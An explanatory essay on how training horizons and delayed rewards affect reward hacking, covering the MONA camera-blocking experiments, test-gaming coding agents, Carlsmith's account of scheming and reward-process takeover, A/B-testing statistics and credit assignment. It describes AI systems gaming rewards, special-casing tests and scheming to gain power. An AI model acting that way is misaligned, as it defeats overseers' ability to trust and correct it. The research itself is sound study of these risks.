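Both language-model tasks had only two steps. An experiment with longer sequences used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, and every other step reduces the total by 0.01. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode doesn't end and it can collect the reward twice. Suppose the intended route takes 8 steps and blocking the camera takes 20. The agent earns 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 on the intended route and 2 − 0.18 = 1.82 by blocking the camera. The penalty for the extra steps is small compared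 with the second reward, so blocking the camera is the better choice if the agent's horizon includes the second reward when it decides whether to block.

The agent used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every position and looks one step further ahead with each pass. The researchers could set the optimization horizon exactly by choosing the number of passes. For foresight approval, they calculated how good each position was for an agent that pushed in a single box, and added this to the ordinary reward. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designer wanted. As the horizon grew towards 50 steps, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

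They then added random errors to the approval. An agent with a one-step horizon has only the approval to guide it, so it failed the task more often. A longer horizon helped because the agent could work out for itself where the reward was. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. But the errors made that horizon longer, and so closer to the length at which gaming begins. If overseers are poor at judging what will prove useful, a designer therefore has to accept more risk of gaming to get a system that works.

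A longer horizon tends to increase gaming, but not always, and Farquhar and colleagues include a counterexample. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead gets 91 again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can start a multi-step scheme by accident because the first steps happen to bring high reward immediately. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for schemes, which seems reasonable, but they could not turn this into a general guarantee.

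### Approval that depends on the outcome

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's usefulness could wait and observe what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. A frozen AI model, which training did not change, completed the task from the current step, and its result was used as the approval for that step. Multi-step gaming quickly returned, even though the horizon was still one step, because the agent could create situations for the frozen model to exploit without having to cooperate with its own future self.

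A long lag can bring back the incentives of a long horizon, even if the horizon in the training algorithm is one step. Suppose the company treats each of the coding assistant's edits as a separate episode and scores it by its three-month outcome. Multi-step gaming could still arise, though the company might think single-edit episodes rule it out. The January tests would be scored in April, after the February edit had passed them and everything looked fine, so the overseer would be assigning credit backwards through time, just as ordinary training does.

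Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safe end, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive but still fairly safe option is to ask whether the action looks useful for an agent that will continue on its own. Overseers could also rely on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice that an action sets up an exploit and forecast a high reward without saying why. The next options are simulations in which the overseer finishes the task, followed by simulations in which the AI finishes it. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real result and repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would have made, which removes MONA's benefit.

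Hindsight feedback, as Liang and colleagues used it for shopping advice, is towards that far end, and it worked well. The two results are compatible because they concern different failures. A chatbot that invents a product feature has gamed its rating in a single reply. Foresight approval can't prevent that if the person giving it believes the reply, but seeing the product shows that the claim was false. The interaction also ends with the purchase, so the chatbot has little chance to arrange the outcome over several steps. A coding assistant that works on the same program for months has many such chances, and its own actions partly determine the outcome.

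Farquhar and colleagues conclude that foresight approval is the safer choice for future superhuman systems, with another method handling single-step gaming. That recommendation depends on such a method existing. They suggest scalable oversight, a family of techniques that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone, but they write that every existing proposal works only up to a point. If an overseer can't tell a good payroll edit from a bad one by reading it, MONA will train the assistant to produce edits that look good to that overseer, and the company will lose the payslips as a check.

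### What short horizons give up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's one-step optimization finds an optimal policy if the overseer knows the true long-term value of every action under an optimal policy. If the overseer knows only how well an expert would do from each position, MONA still does at least as well as that expert, by the measured reward, so the method can go beyond imitation. But nobody has an ideal overseer for most real work, and people would not approve a strategy like AlphaGo's 37th move if they took it for a mistake. Requiring approval therefore keeps out excellent strategies that nobody understands as well as harmful ones.

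Single-step gaming is still possible in the test-writing task. At the programming step, the model could write code that recognises the ten expected inputs and returns the matching answers. This needs no preparation in an earlier step, so MONA has no effect on it. The designer can shrink the steps until an overseer can evaluate each one accurately, though they might have to be very small for a very capable system.

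For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought it was probably unnecessary and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that a developer couldn't tolerate even rare disguised failures. They argue that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever survives is resistant. Christiano makes a similar argument about late penalties, with delayed discovery in place of the weak monitor. Their advice also assumed that developers could still detect gaming and patch it before it did serious harm, so developers should reconsider it if that stops being true.

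There has been little follow-up work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera grid and asked what happens when a trained model supplies the approval instead of a perfect calculation. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with PPO blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data but didn't repeat the full training.

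For the new experiments, Heath trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict gaming, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version showed no gaming but carried out the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems right, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little opportunity to discover camera-blocking, so the lack of gaming is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

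Coding agents seem to game more on larger tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) measured a "reward hacking gap", in percentage points, that validation scores alone don't reveal. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. The gap was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear. *SpecBench* attributes the growth mainly to the number of ways parts of a large program can interact, rather than to the difficulty of any one part. The comparison varies task length, not the training horizon, so it shows that longer tasks leave more room for gaming but not that long-horizon training causes it. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could do so by rewarding only the final result, which leaves all the intermediate steps unconstrained.

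### Goals that outlast the episode

All of these arguments concern behaviour whose benefits come before the reward arrives. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers whether a model might also come to care about what happens afterwards. It treats such "beyond-episode goals" as a precondition for scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Training can directly punish a model only for consequences that affect an update to it. If training runs from January to the end of June, no update can reflect anything that happens more than six months after an action. Training gives no direct support to a more distant goal, and penalises it whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Carlsmith points out that this holds for month-long episodes as much as for five-minute ones. A month is still very short compared with the indefinite future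 that a schemer would care about.

But training can leave a model with a longer-term goal if that goal doesn't reduce its reward. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes. "Get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "get as many coins as possible, ever" may lead to the same behaviour in that time and earn the same reward. Training might then produce the open-ended goal for some other reason, such as because it is simpler to represent.

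Carlsmith thinks long episodes make scheming somewhat more likely, for two reasons that no experiment supports. First, a model trained on month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. Both would be useful to a schemer, so training would have less to teach the model before it could scheme. Second, Carlsmith has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about outcomes over a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits to not knowing how to justify it.

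In a month-long episode, even a model that cares only about its reward that month would have reason to support an attempt to take control of the reward process, if the attempt would increase its reward before the month ended. A five-minute episode leaves far less time for such an attempt to succeed. In this respect, a longer episode makes an ordinary reward-seeking model behave more like a schemer.

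Edelman gave a statistical reason to expect that models won't develop open-ended goals. A model with a distant goal has to work out, within each episode, that doing the assigned task well serves that goal. A model whose goal is simply to do the task can improve through training over thousands of episodes, so it should usually score better. Christiano responded that deceptive models needn't be common to matter. If the straightforward reward-seekers tamper too much to be usable, a company that keeps whichever models work may be selecting the deceptive ones.

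Companies may also try to get long-term results without long episodes. Training a model to maximise profit over a year would take many year-long attempts, and there isn't time for them. A company could instead reward each action by how likely it seems to increase the year's profit. The model might then learn to optimise the company's assessments, or it might learn to care about profit itself. In the second case, training would have succeeded, but it would also have created a beyond-episode goal by Carlsmith's definition. If the assessments are accurate and hard to manipulate, a model that cares about profit could even score better, just as an employee who focuses on the job may get better reviews than one who spends the day thinking about the reviewer.

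Foresight approval is an assessment of this kind, so a one-step horizon doesn't guarantee a model that is indifferent to the future. A comment on *3 levels of threat obfuscation* gives an example in which an AI proposes step 84 of a plan to found a company, and a supervisor may audit that single step. The AI doesn't know what the supervisor is thinking, but it can predict fairly well what the supervisor will approve by asking whether the step would help the company in the long run. Caring about the company's future therefore raises the AI's audit scores, and training reinforces the caring without anyone intending it.

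Waiting for real outcomes has an advantage in shaping a system's goals. An assessor may correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people. A reward based on the actual results after three years could reflect that harm. Carlsmith worries that assessments made in advance are too coarse to distinguish the long-term goal a designer wants from similar goals the designer would reject. Real outcomes distinguish them better, but using them requires long episodes, which carry the other risks.

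Some work may not require the choice. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval could still help by proposing one step at a time, as long as the person can recognise a good step. People can often check a plan they couldn't have devised. Carlsmith grants that some tasks may be too hard even to check, and that developers may train for long horizons anyway if the results are better. But when checking fails because the AI has persuaded the person, the likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, rather than a plan to take control.

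## Noise and slower learning cycles

A real outcome can expose work that only looked good, but a long delay makes it harder for the company to learn from that outcome in three ways. More happens between the action and the measurement, so unrelated causes account for more of the score. The company can complete fewer rounds of learning in a year. By the time a score arrives, the company has usually replaced the policy that produced it.

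### How many users a late signal needs

Companies usually measure whether a change helps with an A/B test, which randomly gives one group of users the old version and another group the new one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the standard rule for the size of each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure across users, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a click, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the base rate.

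The 16 comes from two conventions. A test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, and should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Both hold if δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference between two groups is σ√(2/n), so n is 15.68σ²/δ², and Kohavi and colleagues round 15.68 up to 16.

If 20% of users click on a recommendation, detecting a rise of 1 percentage point takes 16 × 0.16 / 0.01² = 25,600 users per group. If 80% of users return the next month, detecting a rise of 0.2 percentage points takes 16 × 0.16 / 0.002² = 640,000 users per group. The variance is 0.16 in both cases, so the second test needs 25 times as many users only because the effect is a fifth of the size.

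Effects on late outcomes tend to be smaller because a change reaches them only through earlier steps. If one more user in a hundred clicks, and a click makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to return, retention rises by 0.2 points. Retention also depends on prices, rival services and users' free time, which the change doesn't affect. Many changes also affect only some users. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) points out that a 10% gain in a segment that makes up 1% of the business is a gain of about 0.1% overall. The paper also reports that at sites like Microsoft's search engine Bing, most experiments fail and the successful ones improve key measures by 0.1% to 1%.

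In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) analysed 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Real effects accounted for only about 10% of the variance in measured effects on the company's slow main measure, profit up to four weeks after the test. The rest was noise. For faster measures, the median share of variance due to real effects was 76%.

A company that ran the retention test with only 25,600 users per group would have about an 8% chance of detecting the improvement. The measured rise would have to be at least 0.69 points to count as significant, so any significant rise would be more than three times the real one. A training algorithm averages over all its noisy scores instead of testing for significance, but it too needs 25 times as many scored actions for an effect a fifth of the size to stand out equally well from the noise.

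### Why a longer test may not help

More days of data from the same people add less information than data from new people would. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) examined 500 YouTube experiments and tracked the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. For daily active users, the interval was on average only 24% narrower after 14 days than after one day. It would have been 73% narrower with a new set of users each day.

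The reason is that a second day of data on someone mostly repeats the information from the first. If activity on any two days has a correlation of ρ, averaging over T days multiplies the interval's width by √((1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T). A correlation of 0.55 reproduces YouTube's 24% narrowing. If the correlation stayed at 0.55 no matter how far apart the days were, even an endless test would narrow the interval by only 26%.

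Waiting can still help if the effect grows over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which covers a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, a measurement at two weeks captures about 30% of it, and one at three months captures nearly 90%. Detecting an effect at 30% of its full size takes about 11 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

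### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Early measures need fewer users, but they can make a harmful change look good. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing test in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better by comparison. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by these measures.

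To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't measure satisfaction because the experiment's design fixes it. Queries per session is hard to interpret, since more queries may mean that people are struggling, but fewer may mean that they have given up. The remaining measure is sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied and come back more often.

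Sessions per user is much harder to change, and harder to measure. Its confidence interval, as a percentage of the average, barely narrowed over 31 days. Users kept joining the test, but the spread between heavy and light users grew faster than the average did, which cancelled the benefit of the larger sample. Bing therefore needed more users per day rather than more days. In *Seven Rules of Thumb*, Kohavi and colleagues add that few experiments significantly improve sessions per user, and say they would look for a bug if a test showed a 2% gain.

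The 2012 paper doesn't report how the bug affected sessions per user, so the case is better evidence against the early measures than for that later one. But Sigerson and colleagues cite another study in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The workshop's participants thought such reversals between short-run and long-run effects were rare, but more common when a change affects quality or relevance.

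Bad experiences can also distort later measurements. In another Bing test, Kohavi and colleagues found that users who had encountered a serious bug had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour after three months. A company that reused those users in its next test could mistake the bug's lingering effects for effects of the new version.

### Four rounds a year

A three-month lag allows only four rounds of learning a year if each round has to build on the results of the last, while a one-week lag allows 52. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining faults that its signal can detect, and the weekly signal can detect only half of all faults, then after a year the weekly signal will have removed nearly all of that half. A three-month signal that detects every fault will have removed only 34% of the total, and will not overtake the weekly signal until its seventh round, after 21 months.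 This example leaves out the three-month signal's extra noise, which would slow its progress, and any new faults created by training on the weekly signal.

The company could overlap its rounds by starting a new policy every week. It would then get results every week, but would have to design each policy without knowing how the previous 12 had turned out.

*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024), written with the music service Spotify, gives two more objections to year-long tests. Better algorithms may appear in the meantime and go untested, and some users are stuck with a poor algorithm for the whole test. Sigerson and colleagues report that most platforms therefore run short tests and extrapolate.

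### The price of delay in theory

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret. This is the total reward from the best single option, picked with hindsight and used in every round, minus the total that the learner actually earned:

regret = Σ rₜ(best option) − Σ rₜ(option chosen in round t)

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that the effect of delay depends on whether the problem is stochastic, with each option's rewards drawn from a fixed distribution, or adversarial, where rewards can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the learner.

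When the distribution is fixed, a late result is as informative as a prompt one. Joulani and colleagues' method stores results as they arrive and passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm when it asks for them. While it has no stored result for the option that the algorithm wants to try, it keeps using that option. The only cost is some extra use of inferior options:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

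Δᵢ is how much worse option i does on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the largest number of option i's results that are pending at any one time.

In an adversarial problem, a result may be obsolete by the time it arrives. For a lag of τ rounds, one method rotates among τ + 1 copies of the learning algorithm. Each copy receives the result of its last turn before its next one, so it runs as if there were no delay, but it learns from only one round in every τ + 1. If the regret without delay is at most f(n) over n rounds, the total regret with delay is at most (τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)). When f(n) grows in proportion to √n, as is typical, the delay multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1).

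For example, suppose two options differ by 0.1 on average, feedback arrives 99 rounds late, and regret without delay is √n after n rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, regret without delay is 100. Delay raises the upper limit on regret to about 110 in the stochastic problem and 1,000 in the adversarial one. Over a million rounds, the limits are about 1,010 and 10,000.

The difference arises because an adversary can keep the rewards constant for a block of 100 rounds and then change them. The learner makes all 100 choices before seeing any result from that block, so one bad guess loses 100 times as much reward. This argument proves that the multiplication is unavoidable if the learner eventually sees the reward of every option. Joulani and colleagues had no such proof for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose.

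In adversarial bandit problems, later work lowered the bound on regret under delay. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) recounts that an early bound for K options, T rounds and a constant delay d was of order √(dKT log K). *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) reduced this to √(KT) + √(D log K), where D is the sum of all the delays, which is the best possible up to a constant. With 100 options, a million rounds and a delay of 100, the bound falls from about 215,000 to 31,000, leaving constants aside. Delay again adds a separate term, but this term keeps growing because D grows with every round, whereas in stochastic problems it stays roughly fixed. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gave one algorithm that nearly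 matches the best possible result in both adversarial and stochastic problems.

Real products fall somewhere between the two. A three-month-old result on whether a payroll edit calculates tax correctly is still informative, because the calculation doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. Spammers and online sellers change their behaviour once they see what a ranking system rewards, so a result from three months ago may describe a trick that nobody uses any more.

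But a slow reaction can also discourage people from gaming the system. A seller who looks ahead may accept a loss now to mislead the learner, so *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) recommends systems that react little, or late, to feedback. Suppose a deception costs the seller 1 now and brings in 10 when the system reacts, and the seller discounts the future by 10% a round. The later gain is worth 9 to the seller if the system reacts after one round, and less than 1 if it reacts after 22. In the simplest version, a delay of D rounds can multiply regret by up to D. The delay doesn't deter an AI system in training from gaming, because training gives a late score full weight unless the designer discounts it. Regret is also calculated from whatever reward the learner receives, so these theorems bound the loss from delay but count gamed reward as real.

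### Learning from a policy that no longer exists

If a company retrains its coding agent about every five hours, as Cursor does, a three-month-old edit comes from a policy more than 400 versions old. The usual correction gives each old record an importance weight, the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy would:

w = π_new(action) / π_old(action)

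Saito and colleagues explain that reweighting old records gives the right answer on average but can greatly increase the variance. Part of that variance is the average of w²σ², where w is a record's weight and σ² is the noise in its reward. If the old policy asked a clarifying question 1% of the time and the new one asks half the time, each old question counts 50 times. With equally noisy rewards, the noise term is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, or about 25 times what fresh data would give, so the company needs about 25 times as many records. A long lag raises both w² and σ², since the policy has had more time to change and late rewards are noisier. Reweighting can't help with actions the old policy never took.

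AI developers face a milder version of this problem when some machines generate a language model's answers while others update the model. *GAC* (2026) tested training on answers from a version of the model 16 updates old. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's own correction reached 53.7% accuracy, against 53.8% with fresh data, while other corrections fell 4 to 5 points short. At 32 updates, uncorrected training collapsed. *COPC* (2026) kept training stable at 64 updates, while most of the methods it was compared with collapsed late in training on search tasks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that older data slowed early learning even when training didn't collapse.

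These numbers don't translate directly to a three-month lag, because many small updates may change a policy less than a few large ones. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: limiting the lag, returning to fresh data at every step, and changing the training objective to tolerate old data. If the outcome takes three months, only the third is possible without slowing the updates.

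Even a perfect correction estimates how the new policy would have done three months ago, with the users and codebase of that time. The company could remove the mismatch between policies by keeping its policy unchanged until the scores arrive, but that would limit it to four rounds a year again.

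## Working out which action earned a late reward

Even a company with plenty of recent late scores has to work out which actions earned them, a problem called credit assignment. Researchers studied it long before language models existed, and most methods for today's coding agents adapt a few older ideas.

Suppose an attempt consists of N independent decisions. Each is a choice between two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the assistant picks at random. The company sees only the total. To measure the effect of one decision, it can compare the average total of attempts that took the first option with the average of those that took the second. The true difference is 1, but each of the other N − 1 decisions adds a variance of 1/4 to every total. With M attempts split evenly between the options, the standard error of the difference is

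√((N − 1)/M).

Reducing this to 0.1 takes 100(N − 1) attempts, or 900 for ten decisions and 99,900 for a thousand. If the company could see the decision's own score, one attempt with each option would be enough.

The same attempts can be used to estimate the effects of all N decisions, and a rougher estimate needs fewer of them. A standard error of 0.5 takes 3,996 attempts for a thousand decisions. Nearly all of these are needed because the other decisions are treated as noise. If the company recorded every choice and solved for all the effects at once, 1,001 suitably varied attempts would give exact answers for a thousand decisions. This works only if the effects add up, nothing else affects the score and the same decisions come up in every attempt. A coding agent meets none of these conditions, since its third command determines which fourth commands would be useful. Credit assignment methods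 try to remove the noise caused by the other decisions under weaker assumptions.

### Waiting for the total or predicting it

Monte Carlo learning credits each action with all the reward that came after it. This credit is right on average, but it includes the noise from every later decision.

Temporal-difference learning replaces most of that noise with a prediction. It uses a value function V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate, plus any reward received on the way:

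δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose a repair earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds, and the value function estimates a 40% chance of success before the assistant opens an error log and 70% afterwards. With γ = 1, opening the log earns a credit of 0.3, even if the assistant later ruins the repair with a bad edit. Errors in the value function's estimates carry over into the credit.

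The algorithm also has to learn the value function, and a late reward makes this slow. Each update moves the estimate for one situation towards the estimate for the next, so in the basic version the effect of a reward travels back one step per attempt. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that temporal-difference learning can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. In Monte Carlo learning, the number of situations whose estimates a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially.

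The severity of the first problem depends heavily on the learning rate. In a fixed chain of steps with one reward at the end, an algorithm that gives equal weight to all its past updates needs about 9,000 attempts to move the estimate ten steps before the reward halfway to the right value. For the estimate twenty steps before the reward, it needs nearly 200 million. If each update instead moves the estimate a fixed 10% of the way to its target, the same progress takes only about 100 and 200 attempts. However, the estimates then stay noisy, because recent results always carry the most weight.

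Generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, mixes the two approaches. An action's credit is a weighted sum of its own δ and all the later ones:

credit for step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the action's own δ counts, so the credit depends entirely on the value function. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual later reward minus V for the starting situation. With γ = 1, a δ from 64 turns later gets a weight of about 4% at λ = 0.95 and 53% at λ = 0.99.

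More data can reduce noise, but Schulman and colleagues point out that bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. A λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 introduces bias even if the value function is accurate, because it undervalues distant rewards. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

PPO normally calculates credit this way, using a second neural network as its value function. Zhang describes a recent version for language-model agents, AgentPRM, which estimates a value after each turn. Its developers reported that it needed an eighth as much data as a method that repeatedly finishes the task from each turn. Those repeated runs are resource-intensive when each needs its own software environment.

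### Splitting up the final reward

RUDDER converts the late reward into earlier ones. It trains a network with a memory on completed attempts to predict the final total reward at every step. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction.

In a hypothetical repair attempt, the assistant fails and receives a reward of 0. The predicted reward starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 when the assistant finds the right file, drops to 0.1 after a bad edit and stays there through a dozen harmless commands. Finding the file earns 0.1, the bad edit earns −0.5 and the harmless commands earn nothing. A final correction of −0.1 accounts for the gap between the last prediction and the actual reward.

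Because the pieces always add up to the original reward, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. An action that only makes the attempt look promising earns some reward at first, but a later correction takes it back. But the simplest form of RUDDER credits each action only with its immediate piece, so the correction falls on some other action. If the predictor is flawed, training can then reinforce actions that inflate its predictions.

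Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by adding it to PPO. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20, and ended with higher scores on 29 and lower on 23. The overall lead was narrow, but the gains were larger in games with long delays. In Bowling, where the reward came at the end of the episode, RUDDER reassigned it to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The researchers warn that the extra network adds computing time, works poorly on very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

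Later methods simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the total reward evenly among the steps and another that fits rewards to random selections of steps. For language-model agents, Zhang cites SPA-RL, in which a small network gives each situation a progress score between 0 and 1, and each step's reward is the increase in that score.

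### Reasoning back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much a past action had to do with it. Their measure is a ratio:

(probability of the action, given the outcome) / (probability of the action under the policy)

Suppose the assistant opens the error log first in 20% of all attempts, but in 60% of the attempts that find the fault. The ratio is 3, which by Bayes' rule means that the assistant finds the fault three times as often after opening the log first as it does overall. If it greets the user first in half of all attempts and in half of the successful ones, the ratio is 1.

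Each later reward counts towards an action in proportion to the ratio minus 1. Opening the log is credited with twice the reward for finding the fault, and the greeting gets no credit, however close it came to the reward. Generalized advantage estimation instead uses λ to discount rewards by their distance in time from the action, whether or not the action mattered. The algorithm can also use the ratio to learn about actions that it didn't take in a given attempt.

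Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on three small artificial tasks, with 100 runs each. In one, only the first choice affected the final reward, and random rewards along the way obscured its effect. The version that used the situations the agent later reached handled the noise best. The version that used only the total reward did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it remained unclear how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data.

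Newer hindsight methods use a language model to assign credit. In HCAPO, which Zhang describes, the model reads the whole transcript after the attempt and writes out how each turn could have gone differently. This avoids running the alternatives, but the credit then depends on the model's predictions of what would have happened. An attempt's success doesn't show whether a particular turn helped or the assistant was lucky.

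Sometimes no method can determine from the transcript which action earned the reward. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip. The action always matches the coin, the reward is always 1, and the record leaves out the coin. The same record could come from a world where taking action 1 instead of action 0 would raise the average reward by half a point, or from one where it would lower the average by half a point. An engineer who knew something the log didn't capture could create the same ambiguity in a company's data. Restoring the original situation and trying the other action would resolve the ambiguity.

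### Paying for progress

Designers can also add their own early rewards, a practice called reward shaping. This often speeds up learning, but the agent may then collect the extra rewards and neglect the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on reward shaping, gives the example of a bicycle that has to move along a row of positions to a goal worth 100. Each move on the way costs 1. To help the bicycle learn, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. With no time limit or discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who had this problem in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for driving away,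 and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution is to charge 3 for every move away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent adds up the extra rewards over an attempt, discounting each by its delay, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. If the potential at the end is 0, the sum is −Φ(start) whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other added reward can make a worse policy score highest in some environment.

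At the payroll company, a designer might give the assistant a reward of 1 each time a failing test starts to pass. The assistant could then earn unlimited reward by repeatedly breaking a test and fixing it. If the designer instead rewards changes in a potential equal to the number of passing tests, breaking a test subtracts as much reward as fixing it adds. The designer also has to take back all the progress points when the attempt ends, before adding the real reward. If the assistant can keep them, it may earn more by fixing nine trivial tests than by fixing the payroll.

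Shaping is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the original reward, so if that policy cheats, it remains the best after shaping. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to count all later rewards. With a one-step horizon, the algorithm doesn't count the later loss of the added points, so the agent's behaviour depends directly on the potential. Foresight approval has this dependence by design and relies on the overseer's judgement being good. Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation is a form of shaping, with the value function as the potential and λ as an extra discount on later rewards. This is why errors in the value function can affect what the policy learns when λ is below 1.

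Shaping may also do little about the delay, because the late reward still arrives at the same time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a task in which the right first two moves gave an immediate reward of -50 and a reward of 150 at step 20, while any other start gave an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than several forms of potential-based shaping. A potential equal to the true value of each situation would make the task easy, but a designer who had one would already have solved most of the credit assignment problem.

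Similar problems arise with process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Zhang describes a method called PURE, whose developers argue that adding up the step scores encourages gaming. Suppose a flawed solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. Adding ten safe but useless steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 11.0. PURE instead uses the lowest score from the current step onwards, so the result is still 0.2 after the padding.

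Companies still use extra rewards that come with no guarantee. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for leaving to-do items unfinished. A model could avoid that penalty by never making a list. Cursor watched for unwanted behaviour during training and sometimes added rewards to correct it, for example when the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments.

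### One score for a whole transcript

Many current systems for training language-model agents give every token in an attempt the same credit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, every token in those two gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task. This is Monte Carlo learning with the group average as a baseline, and it needs no value network.

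The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left this step out for Composer 2 because, when all the attempts are equally correct, it turns tiny differences in style into large differences in credit. Composer 2 also writes summaries of its progress during long tasks, and the final reward applies to these too. Summaries that lose crucial information tend to appear in failed attempts, so training gradually discourages them, but only by comparing many whole attempts.

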